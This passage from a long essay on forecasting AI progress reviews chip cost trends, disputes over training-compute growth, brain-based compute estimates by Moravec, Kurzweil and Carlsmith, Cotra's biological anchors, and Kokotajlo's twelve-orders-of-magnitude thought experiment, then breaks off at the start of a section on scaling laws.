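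In 2015 the roadmap forecast that gate length, one of a transistor's main dimensions, would stop shrinking in 2021. SemiWiki, a trade website, noted that this was more pessimistic than the 2013 forecast and that the obstacle was cost rather than physics. Yet AI chips have kept getting cheaper for the work they do. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

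Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Around 2004, a plot of yield against chip generation pointed steeply downwards, but five generations later the industry considered its yields good, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. The people who forecast yields by extending the plot had assumed that manufacturers would keep adding layers at the same rate, and hadn't allowed for fewer defects in each layer.

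Chip engineers seem to be very good at foreseeing obstacles ten years away, but much less good at predicting whether someone will find a way around them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would suggest this, because leakage follows known physics, while the search for a new insulating material involved much trial and error.

### Simple formulas tested on 62 technologies

If experts struggle to predict workarounds, perhaps a formula that ignores the details can do as well. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium and beer. The two most important are

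Moore: cost = *B* · e^(−*mt*)

Wright: cost = *B* · *x*^(−*w*)

where *t* is time, *x* is the total number of units ever produced, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants fitted to each technology. Under the first formula, a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under the second, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Other formulas used annual production, or combined several of these quantities.

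Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting. They took the data up to some past year, fitted each formula, forecast the cost in a later year and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave them 37,745 errors. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of actual cost divided by forecast cost, and found that its square root grew roughly in a straight line:

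√|log₁₀(actual / forecast)| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead.

A typical forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty. By that standard, the 1994 roadmap's twofold error over six years was large, although the roadmap forecast density, not cost. Some technologies were much less predictable than others, and these differences mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

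Wright's formula did best, with Moore's close behind. One formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Wright's and Moore's formulas performed alike because production usually grows exponentially. If production grows at a rate *g*, a steady yearly fall in cost is also a steady fall per doubling of production, with *w* = *m*/*g*. If production suddenly sped up, their forecasts would differ, because only Wright's formula would predict a faster fall in costs.

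That case matters for AI chips because their sales have surged. Lohn and Musser cite estimates that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.3 years on average since the 1940s, but every three to five years in the decade before they wrote. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since 2023 at 1.7 years. Wright's formula would predict this speedup, but three years is a short period, and the older figures may count low-precision arithmetic differently.

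Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data for each technology, which biased their test by excluding technologies that failed early. Their results therefore apply to technologies that people kept making, such as chips. They also note that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so they regard Moore's law as a reasonable approximation only over short ones.

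Farmer and Lafond later modeled a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, in which each year's unexpected change in cost carries over into all later years. They tested the model on 53 technologies. They argue for using such forecasts alongside expert opinion, which can suffer from herding and vested interests. For decades, American experts' forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

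### How a correct chip forecast gives a wrong training forecast

None of these formulas covers how much money people will spend. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold each year. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts four years of growth in performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year, and assumes that training budgets stay the same. The actual change over those four years is

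FLOP per dollar: 1.49⁴ ≈ 4.9

Dollars per training run: 3.5⁴ ≈ 150

Training compute: 4.9 × 150 ≈ 740.

Although the chip forecast was perfect, the forecaster expected a training run about five times as large, and the actual run was 740 times as large. The training forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 150. Epoch AI directly estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which amounts to 625-fold growth over four years. A small difference between 625 and 740 is to be expected because the rates cover different periods. Tournament organisers who ask forecasters about both training cost and chip prices are right to make them separate questions.

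### The dispute over a 3.4-month doubling

*AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, drew attention to the growth of training runs. They estimated the compute used to train the models behind 15 well-known results, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing program AlphaZero. When a publication described the model in enough detail, they counted its operations. Otherwise they calculated the compute from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33 percent of their peak speed. The two methods agreed to within about 7 percent for AlexNet, but they claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

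Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Had it doubled every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold. (The first version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law.) Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

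Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But they made no numerical forecast. OpenAI said only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term, a claim that is hard to prove wrong.

Others expected the rapid growth to stop. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long the computing power used in experiments could keep growing so fast. According to *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the debate, Carey and the researcher Ben Garfinkel both thought the pace was unsustainable.

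In 2022, Lohn and Musser estimated how long the 3.4-month doubling in compute could continue, using Google's cloud prices. If it did continue, the largest training run would cost $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If FLOP per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips would also run out, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, this would happen only a year later.

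This part of their forecast was certainly right. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already at less than a fifth of the trend value. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Extending Lohn and Musser's figures to that month gives a trend value about 80 times higher.

They were less successful at predicting what came next. They expected a slowdown, probably a gradual one, and advised governments to put less weight on buying compute and more on training researchers. Yet fivefold growth a year is still very fast, and it may not be a slowdown at all. Later estimates from many more models put the doubling time at 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI puts it at 5.2 months since 2020. Amodei and Hernandez had probably overestimated the earlier growth rate, because they had only 15 results, with AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero at the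 top end. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still described growth as slower than in the 2010s.

Lohn and Musser also thought that the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the difficulty of coordinating many chips, and they reported that some experts doubted whether developers could use many more at once. The largest model they discussed, Megatron-Turing, used 4,480 chips in 2021. By 2024 Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 faster ones. The obstacle was real, but engineers found a way past it, as they had with the insulating layer in transistors.

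One of their estimates was surprisingly accurate. They guessed that GPT-4 would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train. The compute estimate is within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later figure for the actual model. But they had defined "GPT-4" by its size, so the match may be partly luck.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

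In August 2024 Epoch AI's researchers approached the problem from the supply side. Instead of asking when a trend line would become absurd, they estimated how large a run each physical constraint would permit by 2030. They assumed that one company could obtain 10 to 40 percent of the available power or chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives these ranges, with chips counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100:

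| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

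Latency is the delay at each training step while data passes through the model's layers one after another. It limits how many steps fit into a few months. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps less and less, so they also need more steps.

The researchers judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. They estimated the run's power needs from Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would halve the energy needed, and the run would last three times as long, so it would need only about 200 times the power, or some 6 gigawatts.

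Each of these estimates could be wrong. In November 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data between chips would begin to hold back training at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size considered feasible three months earlier. Developers might reach that point in about three years, though processing much more text per step could raise the limit.

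Two years later, hardware is growing roughly as forecast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, their power needs every 13 months and their hardware cost every year. As of November 2026, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Using all of it for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed would provide about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 260 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 38 times more, or four more years of doubling every nine months. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic would shorten that time. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, and at the measured rate of growth they would pass six gigawatts in about three years.

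The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If training runs continue to grow fivefold a year, they will need a rapidly increasing share of the world's chips or ever longer training times, and neither can increase for long. Growth in training compute should therefore eventually fall towards growth in supply. Lohn and Musser made the same argument about a more extreme trend. But supply can also jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

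The newest training runs are harder to check. Epoch AI's November summary gives a growth rate for leading models but no compute figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the three models Epoch AI ranked highest for capability in September. We can't tell from a fivefold annual trend whether any one of these models fits it.

Epoch AI's researchers also did not forecast whether a company would invest hundreds of billions of dollars. They asked what would be feasible if one did, and said that a full analysis of whether any would was beyond their scope. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had concluded in March that large technology companies could pay for much more growth without government money or a breakthrough in chip manufacturing. Whether companies can and will pay for this growth does not depend mainly on engineering.

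### From hardware to ability

Hardware engineers' forecasts are most useful for the next few years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone who follows construction sites and chip orders can see much of the coming supply. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. For later years, engineers can identify what will run short first and estimate how much it would cost to get more.

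Epoch AI's study of 2030 compared the possible increase in compute with the 10,000-fold increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and suggested that AI might advance as drastically again. The study's work on power and chips supports the comparison of compute, but the suggestion about progress needs a separate argument that another 10,000-fold increase will achieve as much as the last one did, which information about power and chips can't provide.

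Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's trend. He argued that if the progress of 2012 to 2018 had taken a 300,000-fold increase in computing power, people should expect less from each further increase than they had before they knew the number. A more hopeful reader could accept the same hardware figures and still disagree with him.

Hardware forecasts also leave out algorithmic progress. Lohn and Musser note that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet with one twenty-fifth of the operations needed in 2012. Even an exact forecast in 2012 of how many FLOP laboratories would use in 2018 would have missed this. Chip roadmaps don't relate computing power to AI performance, as the chess engineers' measurements related speed to rating, so a chip designer who predicts what future models will do is relying on other people's research.

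## Brain comparisons and the question of a trillion times more compute

A chip engineer can estimate how much compute a thousand dollars will buy in ten years, but not whether that amount is enough for human-level intelligence. Several forecasters have used the human brain as a benchmark for this. They estimate how many operations a brain performs per second, then extend the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that matches it will be affordable. Grace (2015) noted that this calculation requires the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone will pay.

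### Moravec and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. He therefore calculated

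retina: 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

brain: 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec predicted that machines this fast would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He expected AI to keep pace with them because it had in robotics. A computer performing a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one a hundred times as fast could follow a road.

He used chess as a check. By his figures, Deep Blue's chess chips matched a general-purpose computer with a thirtieth of the brain's power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

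In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples were chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed too much computing power. They had instead chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to solve those. Hanson also asked whether, if compute determined the pace of progress, it would make sense to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10¹⁴ operations per second. He claimed only that compute was the main limit under the conditions of the time.

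Anders Sandberg, who commented alongside Hanson, thought the estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But one of his arguments would lower it, because he noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He also made his own estimate from the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He assumed 10⁸ groups of neurons, each linked to 1 percent of the others, with 100 signals per second on each link. If each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec replied that the number of signals was a poor measure of the useful work they do.

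### How Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates fared

Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recounts how his own such estimates had changed since the early 1970s. His first, based on the number of switching operations in the brain, was 10¹² per second. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could build such a machine in about ten years. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that brains were a million times more powerful than computers, and again concluded that ten years could be enough to close the gap. By the end of the 1970s he was predicting a supercomputer with this power in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. For the 1998 estimate he scaled by volume instead, which raised the figure to 10¹⁴.

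Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. The first computer to exceed 10¹² FLOP/s was ASCI Red, in December 1996 at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money, has a rated peak of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A FLOP is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, and a card needs a computer around it, but he was right to within a small factor after 24 years.

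His estimates of the brain's computing power were much less stable. They increased tenfold with each new method, so the target kept rising as computers approached it.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a simulation including the important details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹. It predicts that a $1,000 computer will reach 10¹⁶ around 2023 and the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) puts the first of these milestones around 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reports that he also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation.

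The hardware didn't arrive on time. The 2022 graphics card cost about $1,000 in 2005 money and fell short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 120, or 30 with less precise arithmetic. Kurzweil had assumed computing power per dollar was doubling every year and would soon double faster.

Kurzweil could still be right about 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet requires a longer and harder test. Even if the date is right, he was wrong about both the hardware and the software. He had expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying how it works, but developers trained GPT-4.5 mostly on text.

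Kurzweil's forecast is harder to score because he has since recalled it differently. In a Science Friday interview about a later book, he said he had estimated that human abilities would require about a trillion calculations per second and that this would come in 2029. A trillion is one ten-thousandth of the figure in his 2005 book, though the date is the same.

### Carlsmith asks the neuroscientists

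Moravec and Kurzweil were not neuroscientists. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, approached the question more thoroughly by having its analyst Joseph Carlsmith review the evidence and interview experts. He published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* in 2020. His most direct method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons:

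synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × signals per second (0.1 to 1) × FLOP per signal (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, as Moravec had, and used physics to calculate an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP/s.

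He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10 percent.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
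| Sandberg, 1998 | Links within the cortex | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of each region's function | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulation of each neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Several methods and expert interviews | Probably 10¹⁵ or less |

Neuroscientists can count synapses and record how often neurons fire, but they have much more trouble estimating the number of FLOP per signal, because it depends on which details of a neuron a machine can leave out. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed doubted that the question has a single answer. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), Cao, a philosopher at Stanford's neuroscience institute, does not believe there is one privileged description of the brain's computations. This is another case of the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe, since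 a neuroscientist may know a great deal about the cell but very little about which program could replace it with the least compute.

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's compute would cover only inference, because an adult's brain has already done its learning. An AI developer also has to pay for training.

### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI using only the methods known in 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used several quantities from biology as possible guides, which she called anchors.

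The lifetime anchor is the compute a brain uses while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this anchor by several orders of magnitude because machine learning is less efficient than a child's learning.

The evolution anchor is the compute performed by all nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most with brains about as simple as a nematode worm's, and that together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

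Three more anchors assume that developers train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differ in how long each training example takes. In round numbers, the network needs 10¹⁴ examples and uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of an example, so training with one-second examples takes 10³⁰ FLOP. A program that predicts words gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company may have to wait months for it. Cotra called this delay the horizon. It ranged from a second to about 17 minutes in the short-horizon anchor, up to 12 days in the medium one and up to 32 years in the long one. Moving from one anchor to the next multiplies the compute by about a thousand.

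A final anchor assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but with very long training horizons.

| Anchor | Approximate centre (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ before the upward adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ to 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
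| None of these | Higher still | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely she judged it to be right. The weights of the three lowest anchors add up to 35 percent, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50 percent. The median therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at about 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's median depends more on the horizon than on anything neuroscientists know. Carlsmith's count of signals spans four orders of magnitude, while the horizons span nine. If Cotra had moved all the weight on the three horizon anchors to the short one, 80 percent of her total weight would have been on anchors centred at 10³³ or lower. Neither brain research nor chip design can settle how long the horizon has to be. Machine-learning researchers have more relevant expertise, but in 2020 they had no experience training models for tasks that take months.

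To get a date, Cotra added assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her personal median to 2040. Most of the change came from her new views that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training it might not need long horizons. She also gave some weight to the continued progress of larger models, but brain research had little to do with the change.

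### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on the risks of advanced AI, rejected forecasts based on brain comparisons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

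He also objected to holding methods fixed as of 2020. The compute needed for a task depends on the algorithm, and he thought human-level AI would probably use new algorithms. Cotra's model did include algorithmic progress, as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that a smooth rate can't represent a discovery that makes a hopeless task possible. He thought her median was too late, because somebody might well find a method that needs far less compute.

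Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the anchors mainly as a loose upper limit. If developers could afford as much compute as a brain-sized network with long horizons might need, or even as much as evolution used, he would be surprised if none of them had found a way to build transformative AI by then, whether or not they used a route described in the report.

This reply works for an upper limit, and the energy comparison doesn't weaken it much, because more compute has repeatedly improved AI programs, whereas more electricity does not in itself improve a program. But anyone who makes this reply concedes most of the objection to the median. Even if 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably be enough, we can't infer from that whether 10³⁵ has a 50 percent or a 90 percent chance of being enough.

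### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, turned Cotra's median into a question that readers could answer. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) Researchers have the same ideas as in real history, but a laboratory that used 10²³ FLOP now uses 10³⁵. Kokotajlo asks for the probability that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020.

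This is a conditional forecast with no assumptions about chip prices or budgets. To help readers answer, he sketched five projects that laboratories might try.

| Project | What it would do with the compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, about ten-million-fold to the size of a human brain. Train it on 30,000 video games, and on text and video from the internet |
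| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Organise copies of it into "bureaucracies" that divide up tasks, and select the best over 50,000 generations |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world. This must be a million times more efficient than natural evolution |
| Skunkworks | Run engineering simulations in a million times more detail, and let a search program try a thousand variants of each design for a thousand generations |
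| Neuromorph | Scan a brain, simulate something like it, fill in the missing details at random, and adjust them over 100,000 generations |

Neuromorph is an example of how he calculated the compute required. A detailed model of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a brain of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Simulating a year of its activity takes up to 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute budget would be enough for 10¹⁰ such years, or 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

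Kokotajlo's answer was 90 percent. He said his own reasoning alone would give 99 percent, but he lowered it to allow for unknowns and for people who disagreed. In a later comment he went down to 80 percent because he gave more weight to the possibility that larger models would stop improving, or that the useful tasks would need long horizons. Cotra's median near 10³⁵ implies an answer of about 50 percent, which Kokotajlo estimated by holding a ruler to the graph in her report.

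To find out how much the disagreement mattered, he moved Cotra's probability at 10³⁵ from 50 to 80 percent and kept the shape of her curve below that point. This adds 30 percentage points there. The compute level at which she had given 30 percent lies 60 percent of the way up to her median, so it receives 60 percent of the addition:

30 + 0.6 × 30 = 48 percent.

That level is now almost the median. Cotra's model reached it a little after 2040 and her old median a little after 2050, so the new median date is about ten years earlier. Replacing her assumption about computer prices with a full continuation of Moore's law moved the date by only about five years. Experts on chip prices could therefore settle less of the disagreement than anyone who knew what 10³⁵ FLOP would do.

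### Experts in the comment thread

The post attracted long replies from people in several fields. Kokotajlo had warned readers that he was not an AI scientist and would probably overestimate some possibilities and underestimate others. He added, when discussing simulated evolution, that he was not an evolutionary biologist either.

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, tested Neuromorph on a much smaller animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. With the same cost per neuron, 100 generations of 100 simulated worms that each live for a day would take

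302 × 1.2 million × 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about $3 of computing. If brute search works for brains, he asked, why had nobody produced a convincing worm? Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each of the 302 neurons separately, while human genes have to give more general instructions. Shah answered that even if a worm were a hundred times harder, it would still cost only $300.

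Shah expected any such project to run into many small problems that nobody can foresee without trying it. For example, someone would have to decide how to connect the neurons and feed signals into them, and searching over every possibility would use up the budget. Evidence supports this objection, because it concerns an experiment that researchers already had the resources to run. But Shah and Kokotajlo admitted that they hadn't studied the worm research and didn't want to spend the time. Kokotajlo became less sure of Neuromorph but still rated its chances above 50 percent.

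A former neuroscientist then joined in, and was far more confident than Shah. This commenter guessed how many orders of magnitude more compute various brain models would need, then withdrew those guesses and worked out new ones in *What more compute does for brain like models*. The most detailed model came from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated pieces of rodent cortex. The commenter gave it a 95 percent chance of reaching human-level AI with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and gave about 5 percent to each of two kinds of more abstract model. Shah predicted that none of them would succeed. The commenter's view supported Kokotajlo's side, but Kokotajlo said he wasn't convinced and asked how the commenter had turned the compute estimates into a probability of success.

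The commenter clearly knew the Blue Brain papers well and thought the papers had captured every detail that might matter. But the largest Blue Brain benchmark in the post covers 219,000 neurons, and half a human cortex has about 13 billion. No one had seen a simulation of even the smaller size learn to reason, so knowing the model's parts couldn't justify 95 percent confidence. Neuroscientists have been overconfident about this before. In 2009 Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, said his team could build an artificial human brain within ten years, but it did not.

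An aerospace engineer made a more modest point about Skunkworks, based on daily work. Many of the engineer's problems, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, lack good experimental data, and faster simulation doesn't supply it. Kokotajlo largely agreed. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger suggested that laboratories would do better to spend much of the compute searching for new learning algorithms, which a forecast based only on bigger networks would miss.

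Joe Carlsmith, in a separate exchange that a commenter quoted, gave a probability of 65 percent with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute and 25 percent with six. He had spent more time than almost anyone studying the brain's compute, and his estimate fell between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo was surprised that most readers who answered the poll in the post agreed with him, but self-selected respondents are not a fair sample of experts.

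The sharpest criticism came from a review in the thread, which praised the question but complained that the argument describes the five projects' inputs and never their results. Amp(GPT-7), for example, includes 100 million calls to a model in each run, but Kokotajlo gives no reason to think that 100 million calls would produce a particular ability when 100,000 wouldn't. The reviewer noted that someone could have tried a small version with GPT-3. Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more for the results. He had hoped that critics would explain why each project would fail, and said he had also held back partly because he didn't want to publish a recipe.

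This criticism seems right, and it applies to most of the thread. The chess engineers could extrapolate because they had measured how many rating points each doubling of speed added. Kokotajlo and his critics had no such measurement for transformative AI, so their disagreement rested on how impressive each of them found 10³⁵.

### What anyone can check in 2026

Nobody has come close to using 10³⁵ FLOP. The whole Colossus 2 data centre would supply about 5 × 10²⁷ in a hundred days, a twenty-millionth of that amount. The largest run that Epoch AI's researchers thought feasible by 2030 is 500,000 times too small. Using 10³⁵ FLOP would also take more than 4,000 times the electricity the United States generates in a year, at the rated efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip.

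Developers have also improved their methods since 2020. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models, the reduction over six years is a factor of about 730. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP today would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. By this measure, the field has already covered more than six of the twelve orders of magnitude. But the factor of three measures how much less compute a new method needs to reach an old result. It doesn't apply to abilities that the old methods might never have reached at any size, which were the subject of Yudkowsky's objection.

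Researchers later tested one small part of the thought experiment. Kokotajlo cited an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that a brain-sized language model would need 10³⁰ FLOP to match people at predicting the next word. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, objected that the estimate relied on a figure for human performance that had no source. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next word and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. The full GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the estimate was too high by more than six orders of magnitude. The error arose because nobody had measured how well people do at this task, and it had little to do with compute.

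The forecasters who compared computers with brains therefore have a track record on hardware, where Moravec did well and Kurzweil less well, but almost none on what a given amount of compute achieves. Kokotajlo did make one claim that can be checked in 2030. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by then if six more orders of magnitude of compute are enough with the ideas of 2020. If it hasn't arrived, he will have to conclude that 10²⁹ FLOP was too little.

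## Scaling-law researchers and the prediction of training loss

Kokotajlo and his critics couldn't settle what 10³⁵ FLOP would achieve because they had no measurements to extrapolate from. Scaling-law researchers measure how loss falls as compute grows and extrapolate to larger models. A laboratory that trains such a model finds out within months whether their forecast of its loss was correct.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50 percent chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10 percent chance. Researchers average this loss over all the tokens in the test text.

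### How to make a scaling law

A researcher trains a series of small models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and fits a curve to their final losses. The simplest curve is a power law,

*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that the researcher adjusts until the curve passes close to the measurements. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−*b*). The points therefore lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The researcher extends the line to the large model's compute and reads off the forecast. Finally, somebody trains the large model and compares. Without this last step, a scaling law only describes the small models.

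In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for such lines in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They varied the amount of data instead of compute. They shuffled each training set and took 0.1 percent of it, then 0.2 percent, then 0.4 percent and so on. For each portion they searched for the model size that made the fewest errors on separate test examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many graphics chips.

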